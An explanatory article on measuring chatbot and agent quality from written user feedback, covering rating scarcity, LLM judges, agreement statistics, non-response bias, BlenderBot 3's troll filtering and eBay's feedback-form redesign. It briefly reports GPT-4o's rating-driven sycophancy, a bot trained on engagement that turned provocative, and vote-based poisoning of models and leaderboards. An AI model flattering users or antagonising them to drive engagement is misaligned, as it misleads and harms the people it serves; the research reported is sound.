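# Written user feedback as evidence of how well AI chatbots and agents perform

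## How a user's words become a measure of quality

Written user feedback is what people say, in their own words, about how well an AI system has served them. It comes from comment boxes, support tickets, public posts and the conversations themselves, as when a user tells a chatbot that it got something wrong. Companies and researchers turn these words into numbers, such as a complaint rate or a ranking of models, and use them alongside benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark score shows whether a system can solve those problems, but it is little evidence of whether a particular person got what they came for. The systems covered here are chatbots built on language models, and agents, which are language models that use tools such as a terminal, files or web search to carry out tasks.

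The approach is older than either. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a general way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems, such as a service that looks up train times. Their formula was:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, meaning how often the details the system recorded (departure city, time of day) match those in the user's assigned scenario, corrected for chance matches. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or repairs, and N puts all the measures on one scale by expressing each value as a distance from the average. The weights α and wᵢ are fitted statistically to users' answers in a satisfaction survey, so those answers determine how much a repair matters. "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening" counts as half a repair because it also supplies a new detail. In a worked example with invented data for sixteen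 users, repairs got a weight of 0.78 and task success 0.40. The system that completed fewer tasks but needed far fewer repairs scored higher, though the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Walker and colleagues warned against applying such weights to other tasks. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a later review, adds that people interpret satisfaction questions differently and that asking them to rate live dialogues is impractical.

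### What users leave behind

Current products collect four kinds of evidence. A button rating is a click on a thumb or a star, with no text. A solicited comment is free text that the product requested. In-conversation feedback is praise, complaint, correction or rephrasing in an ordinary message to the system; it is called pushback when it corrects or rejects an agent's work or reports a failure in it. Behavioural evidence consists of actions such as copying an answer or abandoning the session. Papers define "implicit" feedback differently. *Feedback by Design* (2026) uses the term only for clicks, skips and time spent, and classes corrections as explicit, while other papers call any feedback implicit if the user did not enter it in a feedback form.

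Users rarely click feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, a turn being one user message with the system's reply. About 8% of turns contained a message with detectable sentiment, and roughly seven in eight of those were negative. The gap between clicks and written signals was wider at a large Chinese assistant. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions, each a whole conversation, and counted 65 clicks on "dislike", 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones.

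Data on users' behaviour is also plentiful, but it is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues note that a user may share a reply because it is good or because it is ridiculous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, whether or not they enjoyed it. Leaving is even harder to interpret, because a user who closes the window may have the answer or may have given up, and the log looks the same in both cases.

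Besides being scarce, button ratings can be a poor guide to quality. In the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition for an earlier generation of conversational bots on Amazon's smart speakers, users rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to the bot again. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 of these dialogues, all with the winning bot and all about films. Users gave 44% of them a five. An expert who read fifty of the five-star dialogues gave 27 of them a lower score. Two experts then compared dialogues in pairs, and in about a third of the pairs their choice contradicted the users' ratings. The contradiction rate fell from 45% when the ratings differed by one point, close to the 50% expected by chance, to about 16% when they differed by four.

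The experts had to imagine being the user, so some of those contradictions may be their mistakes. Even so, a one-point difference between two dialogues carries little information. Liang and colleagues accept that many noisy ratings can still show which of two bots is better on average. But the ratings cannot identify the bad conversations or explain them. A click also doesn't show whether the user liked a correct answer or merely an agreeable one. This ambiguity mattered in April 2025, when ratings rewarded sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of accuracy) in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

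### One message, step by step

Words carry more, but somebody has to extract it. Suppose a user of a recipe assistant writes: "No, I asked for the vegan version."

The sample is already skewed at the first step, collection. Another user who received the same beef lasagne may have left without replying. Methods that rely on the user's next message can't be applied to sessions with only one user message, so Nam and colleagues had to leave out about a third of their conversations.

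Next, a program has to detect whether the message is about the previous reply. Negative words are a poor guide. In the Google study, the software often mistook pasted error messages for complaints, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from the log. A program can just as easily miss a complaint like "vegan, please", which contains no negative words. Still, the user's next message helps a classifier judge whether the user was satisfied. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that a classifier reading only the dialogue and the bot's reply detected satisfaction with about 75% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on dissatisfied users). Adding the next message raised this to about 95%. The gain was much smaller in conversations where users did not have to write feedback after a bad reply, with a related score rising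 from about 65 to 71.

The next step is to classify the feedback. A common scheme, set out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), has one class for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. The vegan message seems to point out an error and say how to fix it, but whether the assistant made an error depends on the first message of the session. If the user asked for "a vegan lasagne recipe", the assistant failed. If the user asked for "a lasagne recipe", the assistant did as asked, and the complaint reports a preference that the user had not mentioned. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe almost the same case in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. A user requested a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, and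 the software classified the remark as a correction. They used a second model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to every future user with the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. The rest may be useful for personalising an assistant, but counting it as error would make the assistant look considerably worse than it was.

Scoring turns the label into a number. Nam and colleagues used a five-step scale from −1 (extremely negative) to +1 (extremely positive). The vegan message would probably get −0.5, and a polite note that the recipe contains something the user is allergic to might get −0.5 or even 0. The scale measures tone, which depends as much on the user's temper as on how serious the fault is. Other teams score against a rubric, a written list of criteria, such as the one researchers learned from rated Bing Copilot conversations.

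Combining the scores can then hide problems found in the earlier steps. The Google team averaged the scores within each conversation. Suppose the user goes on to ask about oven time (0) and ends with "great, thanks" (+0.5). The average is zero, the same as for a conversation in which nothing went wrong. That may be fair if the measure is meant to capture how people feel at the end, but it is useless for counting errors. The complaint rate also depends on whether it is calculated per turn or per conversation, because negative conversations at Google ran to about ten turns and neutral ones to about four.

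### Checking the labels

The last step is to compare the program's labels with human ones. The program is nowadays usually an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label, score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. Take 1,000 messages, with invented results:

| | Humans: complaint | Humans: no complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: complaint | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Judge: no complaint | 40 | 880 | 920 |
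| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real complaints, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of real complaints that the judge flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The judge's total of 80 is fairly close to the true 100 only because its 20 false alarms offset half of its 40 misses.

Precision also depends on how common complaints are. If complaints fall to 10 in 1,000, the same judge, with the same rates of misses and false alarms, catches 6 and wrongly flags about 22, so its precision drops to about 21%. Complaints in the Chinese assistant's logs were even rarer, at about one for every 200 sessions.

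Raw agreement in the table is 94%, which sounds excellent. A judge that never flagged anything would still agree with the humans 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers marked 8% and 10% of messages as complaints at random, they would agree 83.6% of the time. With an observed agreement of 94%, κ = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. The judge that never flags anything scores 0. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLM judges agreed often on one lopsided category, yet their κ values were low. On a strict scale that *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* credits to McHugh, 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate agreement and 0.80 to 0.90 is strong.

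Human labels are themselves unreliable. Two of the Google researchers, labelling sentiment with a shared protocol, reached a kappa of 0.72. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog commentary on a large study of ChatGPT conversations, the people who labelled interaction quality for that study reached only 0.13 on a sample of 149. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human annotators on whether a revised answer had fixed the problem. The kappa was 0.81 when the researchers had planted the errors and 0.24 when the feedback came from real users. Validation results from clean, artificial cases may therefore be a very poor guide to performance on real conversations.

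Nam and colleagues drew fifty turns from each sentiment category and found that the automatic label matched the human one 75% of the time, both overall and for neutral turns. If the neutral figure is the share of the software's "neutral" labels that were right, as the sampling suggests, then a quarter of those labels were wrong. Because neutral turns made up about three quarters of the dataset, the software would then have missed more than twice as much sentiment as the 8% it found. These errors do little harm to the study's stated purpose of finding conversations worth reading, but they would undermine a satisfaction rate computed from the same labels.

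LLM judges also err in different directions in different settings. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models whether a user had been satisfied with a reply, showing them the conversation up to and including that reply but not the user's reaction. Every model was better at recognising good replies than bad ones. GPT-5.2 caught the most bad replies, at 65%, while Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model overall, caught 61.5%. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse for coding agents, where LLM judges were harsher than the users. There is therefore no standard correction, and each new product needs its own check against human labels.

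### The people who say nothing

Even if every comment were labeled correctly, there would still be non-response bias, the error that arises because users who give feedback differ from those who do not. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sessions go badly, and users comment on 10% of the bad sessions and 2% of the good ones. This produces 30 comments about bad sessions and 14 about good ones, so 68% of the comments are negative, although only 30% of the sessions were bad.

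Anyone who knew the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users could calculate the true share of dissatisfied users, but usually nobody knows those rates. Tracking the negative share of comments over time helps only while both rates stay constant. If a friendlier comment box doubles the response rate among satisfied users to 4%, there will be 28 positive comments and 30 negative ones, and the negative share will fall to 52% even though the product has not improved.

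Voluntary feedback is not always biased towards complaints. Chen and colleagues asked users for a star rating each time OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, finished a piece of work. Users rated about 5% of interactions, giving a mean of 4.07 out of 5. Rated sessions had more user messages than unrated ones but did not differ noticeably on the other fourteen features measured. Chen and colleagues infer that users who gave no rating probably met similar problems, but the similarity between sessions doesn't prove that those users would have given similar ratings.

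The PULSE framework builds on the 1997 idea. A statistical model learns to predict ratings from the users' sentiment, the agent's failures and events such as saving code to a shared repository. It then fills in the missing ratings, with a correction based on the real ones. In comparisons between versions of the agent, this narrowed the margin of error by about 40%, even though the best predictor's correlation with actual ratings was only 0.29. The correction is valid if rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, which non-response bias puts in doubt. Randomly assigning conversations to versions helps somewhat, because non-response should then affect both versions in the same way, but it helps less if the version itself changes which users leave ratings. That could have happened in the comparison of two models, where rated sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than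 those with Claude Sonnet 4, and the number of messages was the only feature that distinguished users who left ratings from those who didn't.

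## BlenderBot 3: written feedback from the public, and how to discount trolls

When feedback is scarce, a chatbot can ask for it when something seems to have gone wrong. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk bot that did this, called the self-feeding chatbot because its own conversations supplied new training examples. After each message from the user, a classifier estimated the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the estimate fell below 0.5, the bot wrote, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The user's answer went into the training data exactly as written.

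To train the classifier, the researchers had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chat with the bot and rate each reply from one to five. They counted a one as dissatisfied and a three or higher as satisfied, and discarded the twos to separate the classes more clearly. With 1,000 rated examples, the classifier detected dissatisfaction with 84% precision and 84% recall. A list of typical complaint phrases had 91% precision but only 27% recall. The researchers also tried asking for feedback when the bot was least certain of its reply. This caught nearly every mistake, but only 39% of the flagged replies were mistakes, because the bot can also be uncertain when it has several good replies to choose from, such as after a remark about seafood.

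The 84% is probably too high for real use, where many reactions are lukewarm. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) handles those reactions by first asking a language model whether each one is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. The model then scores only the clear verdicts, from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right).

Hancock and colleagues also examined a random sample of 200 answers that people wrote when the bot asked for feedback. Of these, 53% were usable replies, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% phrased a reply as a suggestion ("you could say..."), 14.5% gave an instruction ("answer the question about having children!") and 8% offered several options. To measure how much these answers helped, the researchers trained bots with and without them, then tested how often each bot picked the real next message in a human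 conversation from 20 candidates. For a bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation, adding 60,000 pieces of feedback raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8%. For one trained on 131,000 examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 45.8%.

The gain disappeared when Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy (2020), in *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback*, added the same 60,000 comments to the training data of a stronger model. Its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.5%. Six hand-written rules for removing phrases like "you could say" hardly helped, probably because a comment like "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" describes a good reply without being one. A bot that imitates such comments learns to give feedback instead of replying.

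Their system, Feed2Resp, turned the comments into replies. One network rewrote each comment and was trained to make the result hard for a second network to distinguish from ordinary conversation. A further training objective required that the original comment be recoverable from the rewrite, to preserve its meaning. For example, "Tell me about your favorite show" became "I love watching TV shows and sitcoms like friends". Training on the rewrites raised the strong model's score to 76.0%, even though only about 73% of the 200 rewrites the researchers checked were correct. Picking one message out of 20 is very different from pleasing a user, but the result suggests that the raw comments contained useful information that the earlier method had failed to extract.

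### What the public could click and write

So far the comments had come from paid workers. In August 2022 Meta put a much larger bot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues describe the feedback tools in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Each bot message had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or ads, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which let the user write a comment.

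In an early sample of 9,197 messages from the largest version, users liked 4.0% and disliked 3.0%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first fifteen weeks. Roughly 2% of the bot's messages got a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down. Clicks came from 31% of users and appeared in 19% of conversations. These rates are several times higher than the 0.6% at Google's coding assistant, perhaps because a permanent banner told visitors that the bot had faults and that feedback could help fix them. The researchers trained on the clicks and the menu reasons but not the free text.

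How accurate the clicks appear depends a good deal on how one counts. Shuster and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each rated message, and the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes. In the larger study, crowdworkers agreed with about 90% of likes but only about 51% of dislikes, after weighting the menu reasons by how often users chose them. The two studies used different bot versions, samples and voting rules. The first counted a message as disliked if at least one of the three crowdworkers disliked it, while the second took the majority vote.

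A thumbs-down was much more informative than a thumbs-up. By majority vote, crowdworkers judged 82.5% of unrated messages good, compared with 89.7% of liked messages and about 49% of disliked ones. Only 38% of the messages that users had marked off topic were good by this measure, compared with 53% of those marked nonsensical or incorrect. Crowdworkers' mistakes may explain some of that gap, since a false statement that reads well is easier to miss than a change of subject.

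### Buttons, free text and corrections compared

Before the launch, Meta's researchers had tested which kind of feedback was worth collecting. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,108 tasks that people wanted a chatbot with web search to help with, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then worked through these tasks with a bot, marking each reply as satisfactory or not. For each unsatisfactory reply, they wrote what was wrong and chose the source of the problem. Depending on the choice, they then supplied a better search query, picked out the relevant search result or wrote a better reply. This produced more than 14,000 dialogues.

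The researchers used each kind of feedback to retrain two bots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, and had crowdworkers chat with the retrained bots. The table gives the share of replies the crowdworkers judged good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
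| Corrections to the faulty step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the faulty step, plus ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

(The ratings rows use the better of two training methods.)

Free text came last for both bots, but this is weak evidence against free text itself. The researchers trained the bot to predict the comment, much as Hancock and colleagues had, and that approach had already failed with a strong model in 2020. Ratings ranked above corrected replies for one bot and below them for the other, so neither was consistently better. The results show more clearly that knowing which step failed helps. A user who writes "that's wrong" about an answer based on a bad web search doesn't say that the search caused the error.

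Corrections also require the most work from the user. The researchers warned that requests for detailed feedback might put off members of the public, who can leave, unlike crowdworkers. They thought light or free-form feedback might suit a public site better. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* therefore tried to get corrections out of free text. A model read the bad reply and the user's complaint and wrote a better reply. The method skipped complaints it couldn't use, such as "You are talking nonsense!", and kept about 62% of cases. With corrections from users for only a fifth of the data, it raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.3% in the table.

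The method did not work well on the public's real conversations with BlenderBot 3. It relies on a detector to identify bad replies, and in these conversations, where users did not have to explain a bad reply, the detector's balanced accuracy was only 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later researchers nevertheless returned to free text. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on what users write in ordinary conversations, together with each user's history, and reports gains on reasoning and other tasks.

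### Finding the trolls

A public website also attracts people who want to make the bot misbehave. In about 60,000 of the 228,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations, more than 5% of the messages set off the safety filter. A small test before the launch, with visitors recruited through advertising, drew far less abuse than the weeks after the press coverage. A jump in complaints may therefore reflect only a change in the audience rather than in the bot.

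Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to learn from the helpful users and ignore the trolls. Their test bed was a simpler task, in which simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe and some of them lie. The method goes as follows:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and have it predict the labels of the part left out.
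2. For each label, record the probability that the model gave to the user's choice. A low value means that the label clashes with what the rest of the data would suggest.
3. Combine these values by user, and remove suspicious labels or suspicious users.

In effect, this method scores each user by how much they agree with the others, using a model trained on everyone's labels. The model is useful because two people on a public site rarely rate the same message, so their labels usually can't be compared directly.

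Step 3 can follow several rules. Per-example removal drops any label that the model disagrees with. Per-user removal drops everything from a user whose labels clash too often. A third rule does both. The fourth, Soft PURR (per-user robust removal), gives every label a blended score:

score = α × (probability of this label) + (1 − α) × (average probability of the user's other labels)

It then removes labels that score below a threshold. With α = 1, the user's record makes no difference.

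Suppose three users each rate four replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and α and all thresholds are 0.5. The numbers are invented. Ana is careful, but her last rating is unusual. Ben is careless. Cal flips most of his ratings on purpose, and the model fails to detect the last flip.

| User | Probability the model gave to each rating | Kept: per-example | Kept: per-user | Kept: both | Kept: Soft PURR |
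|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cal | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Per-example removal discards Ana's last rating, which is honest but unusual, and keeps Cal's last rating, which is an undetected lie. Soft PURR keeps Ana's, which scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.63 because her other ratings average 0.87. It removes Cal's, which scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.37 because his other ratings average 0.13. Of Ben's ratings, it removes only the worst, at 0.45.

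In the experiments, half the users were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on all the data had an error rate of 31% on a clean test set (averaged over safe and unsafe messages), compared with 4% without trolls. Per-user removal alone reduced the error rate to 23%, per-example removal to 19%, Soft PURR to 15%, and the two kinds of removal together to 12%. Knowing exactly who the trolls were would have reduced it to 8%.

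However, only 54% of the labels flagged by the best rule were actually false, so it also discarded many correct labels. No method helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit subtly offensive messages and always label them safe. The error was 21% with no filter and 38% with per-user removal. The model has nothing to check the false labels against when nobody labels such messages correctly.

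Safety labels have a more or less agreed right answer but satisfaction doesn't, so a filter that rewards agreement can't easily distinguish a troll from an expert who spots errors others miss, or from someone with unusual taste. If the aim is to find out how well a product serves its users, removing the experts and people with unusual taste could do more harm than the trolls.

Filtering made little difference on the real clicks. Xu and colleagues (2023) used the BlenderBot 3 thumbs to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will judge a reply good. Removing users who disagreed with the model too often raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker labels, a quarter of the number of clicks, gave 88.8%, though crowdworkers had also labelled the test set, which favours a model trained on their judgements. One reason for the small gain from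 filtering may be that people who abused the bot still mostly rated it honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages users liked and 36% of those users marked off topic, compared with 92% and 39% in ordinary conversations.

The researchers then used the clicks, the crowdworker labels and other safety data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%, and on the public site the share of liked messages rose from 2.12% to 3.47%. Crowdworkers also found fewer nonsensical replies, but users marked slightly more (0.52% against 0.38%). That difference could easily be chance, since the users' figures come from only 957 conversations.

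Per-user weighting has not become standard. According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), typical training pipelines never explicitly combine raters' judgements, and training in effect averages them. *LADDER* (2026) tried to reconstruct the strengths and weaknesses of 18 models from feedback, and found that methods that allow for unreliable feedback do not consistently beat simple counting. Correcting every wrong label raised the average score from 0.852 to 0.886, while also filling in the missing feedback raised it to a perfect 1.000. Missing feedback was the bigger problem in that study, and trust scores cannot correct for it or for the non-response bias that comes with it.

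The troll problem also remains unsolved. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user could plant false facts in a model trained on feedback, using only prompts and votes. Simulated attacks in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) show that public rankings based on votes are vulnerable too.

### Reply length and mood as measures

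In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) judged 3.1 million BlenderBot messages by what the user did next, because most users never click to give feedback. They tried several crude signs of a good message: the user replied at all, the reply was long, or its tone was positive or joyful. For each sign, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far. The bot then generated 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

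Crowdworkers compared the new replies with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled unwanted behaviour. GPT-3.5 matched experts more than 90% of the time on the behaviour labels, but it often disagreed with them about which reply was better, so the researchers did not rely on it for the comparison. In the table, the margin is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Signal the bot maximised | Margin over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
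|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive or neutral reply of 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The bot that maximised replies became more provocative but no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that antagonising people is one way to make them answer. A long reply may be a tirade, which a company measuring engagement would count as a success. The bot that maximised long replies won the comparison by the widest margin but was unfriendly more often than the original, so an overall preference score alone would have hidden the problem.

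Rewarding joy halved the controversial replies, but the researchers note that a bot trained this way may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Most of the signals also made the bot ask more questions. When the target was positive or neutral replies, the share of the bot's messages seeking information rose from 32.5% to 60%, and more of those questions were off topic.

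A later study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), found the same bias towards cheerfulness in users' "Love" reactions. It trained a model to predict how often users would click that reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.95. But the prediction mainly captured positive tone, and the study recommends using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

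## eBay's feedback form: getting usable comments and sorting them into themes

BlenderBot 3's feedback menu had a single option for replies that were "nonsensical or incorrect", so nobody could later count the two faults separately. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) set out to design a better feedback form in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. The study, published in October, was a joint project of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay. eBay funded the institute's two researchers, employs the other two authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information.

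Drawing on two decades of collecting feedback, Au (2026) reports in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources* that the vast majority of feedback tools never lead to product improvements. One reason is that researchers usually ask a single broad question because they are afraid of annoying people. When they later ask users what a thumbs-down meant, they find that some disliked how the answer looked, some misread the scale or clicked by accident, and some were angry at a different product.

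### Faults in existing forms

The eBay project began with 40 products that use generative AI, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Eight gave users no way to comment on the AI. For the other 32, the researchers recorded 16 features of the feedback process, such as where it started, which reasons the form listed and whether users could withdraw feedback. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, product managers and legal specialists, reviewed the feedback tools of 12 products. Each watched recordings of three tools and rated them on 11 criteria, using a four-point scale.

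Some feedback tools were hard to find because they appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Others had unclear terms, such as "being lazy" or "overactive refusal". Reviewers also struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and if users can't tell them apart either, a company shouldn't read much into the separate counts. Few forms offered the user any benefit. A line like "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company. Some forms had no option for reporting harm, bias or offensive content, and others hid it on a second menu.

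Differences between the web and phone versions of a product could also distort the numbers. Some products invited both praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on a phone. Their phone versions would look worse even if both versions gave identical answers.

### The prototype and its test

The researchers built an interactive mock-up of a form for four eBay features and tested it in one-hour video interviews with 13 American users. Eight were mainly buyers and five mainly sellers, and their ages ran from 36 to 70. Each watched a video of one feature, imagined a problem with it, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed the researchers how they would report it while thinking aloud. The researchers adjusted the mock-up between sessions. The version they now recommend works like this:

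1. Below the AI's output is a bold label, such as "Share feedback", with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.
2. Clicking a thumb opens a form that names the feature, for example "Tell us more about the issue with eBay's AI Shopping Assistant".
3. The user can choose any number of six to eight reasons, with "Other" at the end. After a thumbs-down, these cover matters such as accuracy, missing information, technical faults, offence, harm and legal or privacy problems.
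4. A medium-sized text box follows, with the label "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)".
5. Next to the Send button, a short privacy note links to details of who will see the feedback and how the company will use it.
6. A thank-you message appears, with a few seconds to take the feedback back. The thumb fills with colour and stops responding to clicks.

Everything after the thumb is optional. Several details of the form came from the interviews. An earlier label, "Do you have any other feedback?", made some people think the text box was only for problems missing from the list. Most participants did not realise they could choose several reasons. Everyone noticed the thumbs when they were below the output, but participants disagreed about whether a click rated that output or the whole feature.

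Some people with a serious problem to report ignored the thumbs buttons, which they took for a simple vote. They looked for a "report" link in a menu or wanted to tell the chatbot directly. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" link.

People who chose "Stereotyping or bias" as a reason also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and many took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. So the researchers reduced three reasons to two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". The shorter list is easier for users, but a company can then count complaints of bias separately only if people describe the bias in the text box.

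Thirteen interviews are enough to find a confusing label, but not to show whether the form would bring in more or better comments, especially since participants were paid $50 to report an imaginary problem. The form might even reduce the number of recorded thumb clicks, because it waits for the user to press Send, while some existing products record a thumb immediately. The researchers also suggest moving frequently used reasons to the top of the list. That saves users time, but a reason near the top may attract clicks partly because people see it first, which would help keep it there.

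### From comments to a list of problems

Turning comments into a list of problems usually means removing duplicates and junk, finding themes, labeling each comment, counting the labels and reading examples. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, did this on a large scale while studying which AI answers on divisive issues people on both sides would approve of. Their 7,434 American participants each read four answers on subjects such as gun control and rated each answer on seven statements. For each answer, they also wrote at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked, which produced 29,736 comments. Some answers were a model's default reply, some argued for one side, and some were "balanced", with a short paragraph for each side.

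To clean the data, the researchers looked for participants who had pasted the same comment under different answers. They also used a language model to flag nonsense and off-topic remarks for a person to review. They removed 51 participants in total. A company should be careful about discarding identical comments, because different customers may have the same complaint. It should count "doesn't work" once for each customer who writes it, however many times that customer sends it.

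To find themes in the comments, the researchers first averaged each participant's seven ratings of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted 0.75 or more as liking the answer (37% of cases) and 0.25 or less as disliking it (8%). They then gave GPT-5 a random sample of 200 comments from one group and asked for 10 to 20 distinct reasons, each with a description detailed enough to use for labelling. They did this three times for each group and merged the lists by hand, keeping even reasons that had appeared only once. This produced 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. The analysis left out the other 55% of comments, although people with lukewarm opinions may have had useful criticisms.

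A smaller model labelled every comment in the two groups using the list for that comment's group, and a comment could receive several labels. The model was given the comment without the answer it was about, because it might otherwise have labelled a fault in the answer that the participant had not mentioned.

**Counting.** Among people who disliked a default answer, 49% called it one-sided and 43% found it oversimplified. Only 6% complained of factual errors. Stray and colleagues also report that people who disliked balanced answers more often found them unclear, at 20% compared with 10% for default answers. But far fewer people disliked balanced answers in the first place. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers that drew each complaint from someone who disliked them:

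| | Default | One side only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Unclear, as a share of disliked | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Unclear, as a share of all | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| One-sided, as a share of disliked | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| One-sided, as a share of all | 3.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% |

By this calculation, balanced answers drew clarity complaints about as often as the others did. A team that looked only at the breakdown of complaints might try to fix a problem that was no worse than before.

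Apparently, 45% of the people who disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided, which is odd because both sides got the same amount of space. They may have felt that the arguments for their side were weak, or the labelling model may have applied the label too freely. Somebody would have to read the comments to find out. One participant responded to a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period". That person objected to the idea that the issue had two sides, so better writing would not have satisfied them.

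Other methods of grouping comments also have weaknesses. *In your own words* (2026) reports that BERTopic, a program that groups texts by similarity, left 17% to 30% of answers to three survey questions about identity without a theme. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes a system that sorted codes (short labels for passages of text) into 10 themes where a person had made 19. The system compared each code with its existing themes, which may have made it more likely to add to one of them than to start a new one. Language models can also split an abstract theme across several categories, as they did with power dynamics in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of research on human-robot interaction.

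### Rare but serious complaints

All these methods work best for common complaints. A complaint that appears in one comment out of 1,000 has about an 18% chance of turning up in a random sample of 200, and about a 45% chance of turning up in at least one of three samples that size. Even if it is sampled, it might not make the list, because GPT-5 was instructed to focus on the most common reasons if it found more than 20. That was sensible for a study of common reasons, but a company looking for hazards would need another method.

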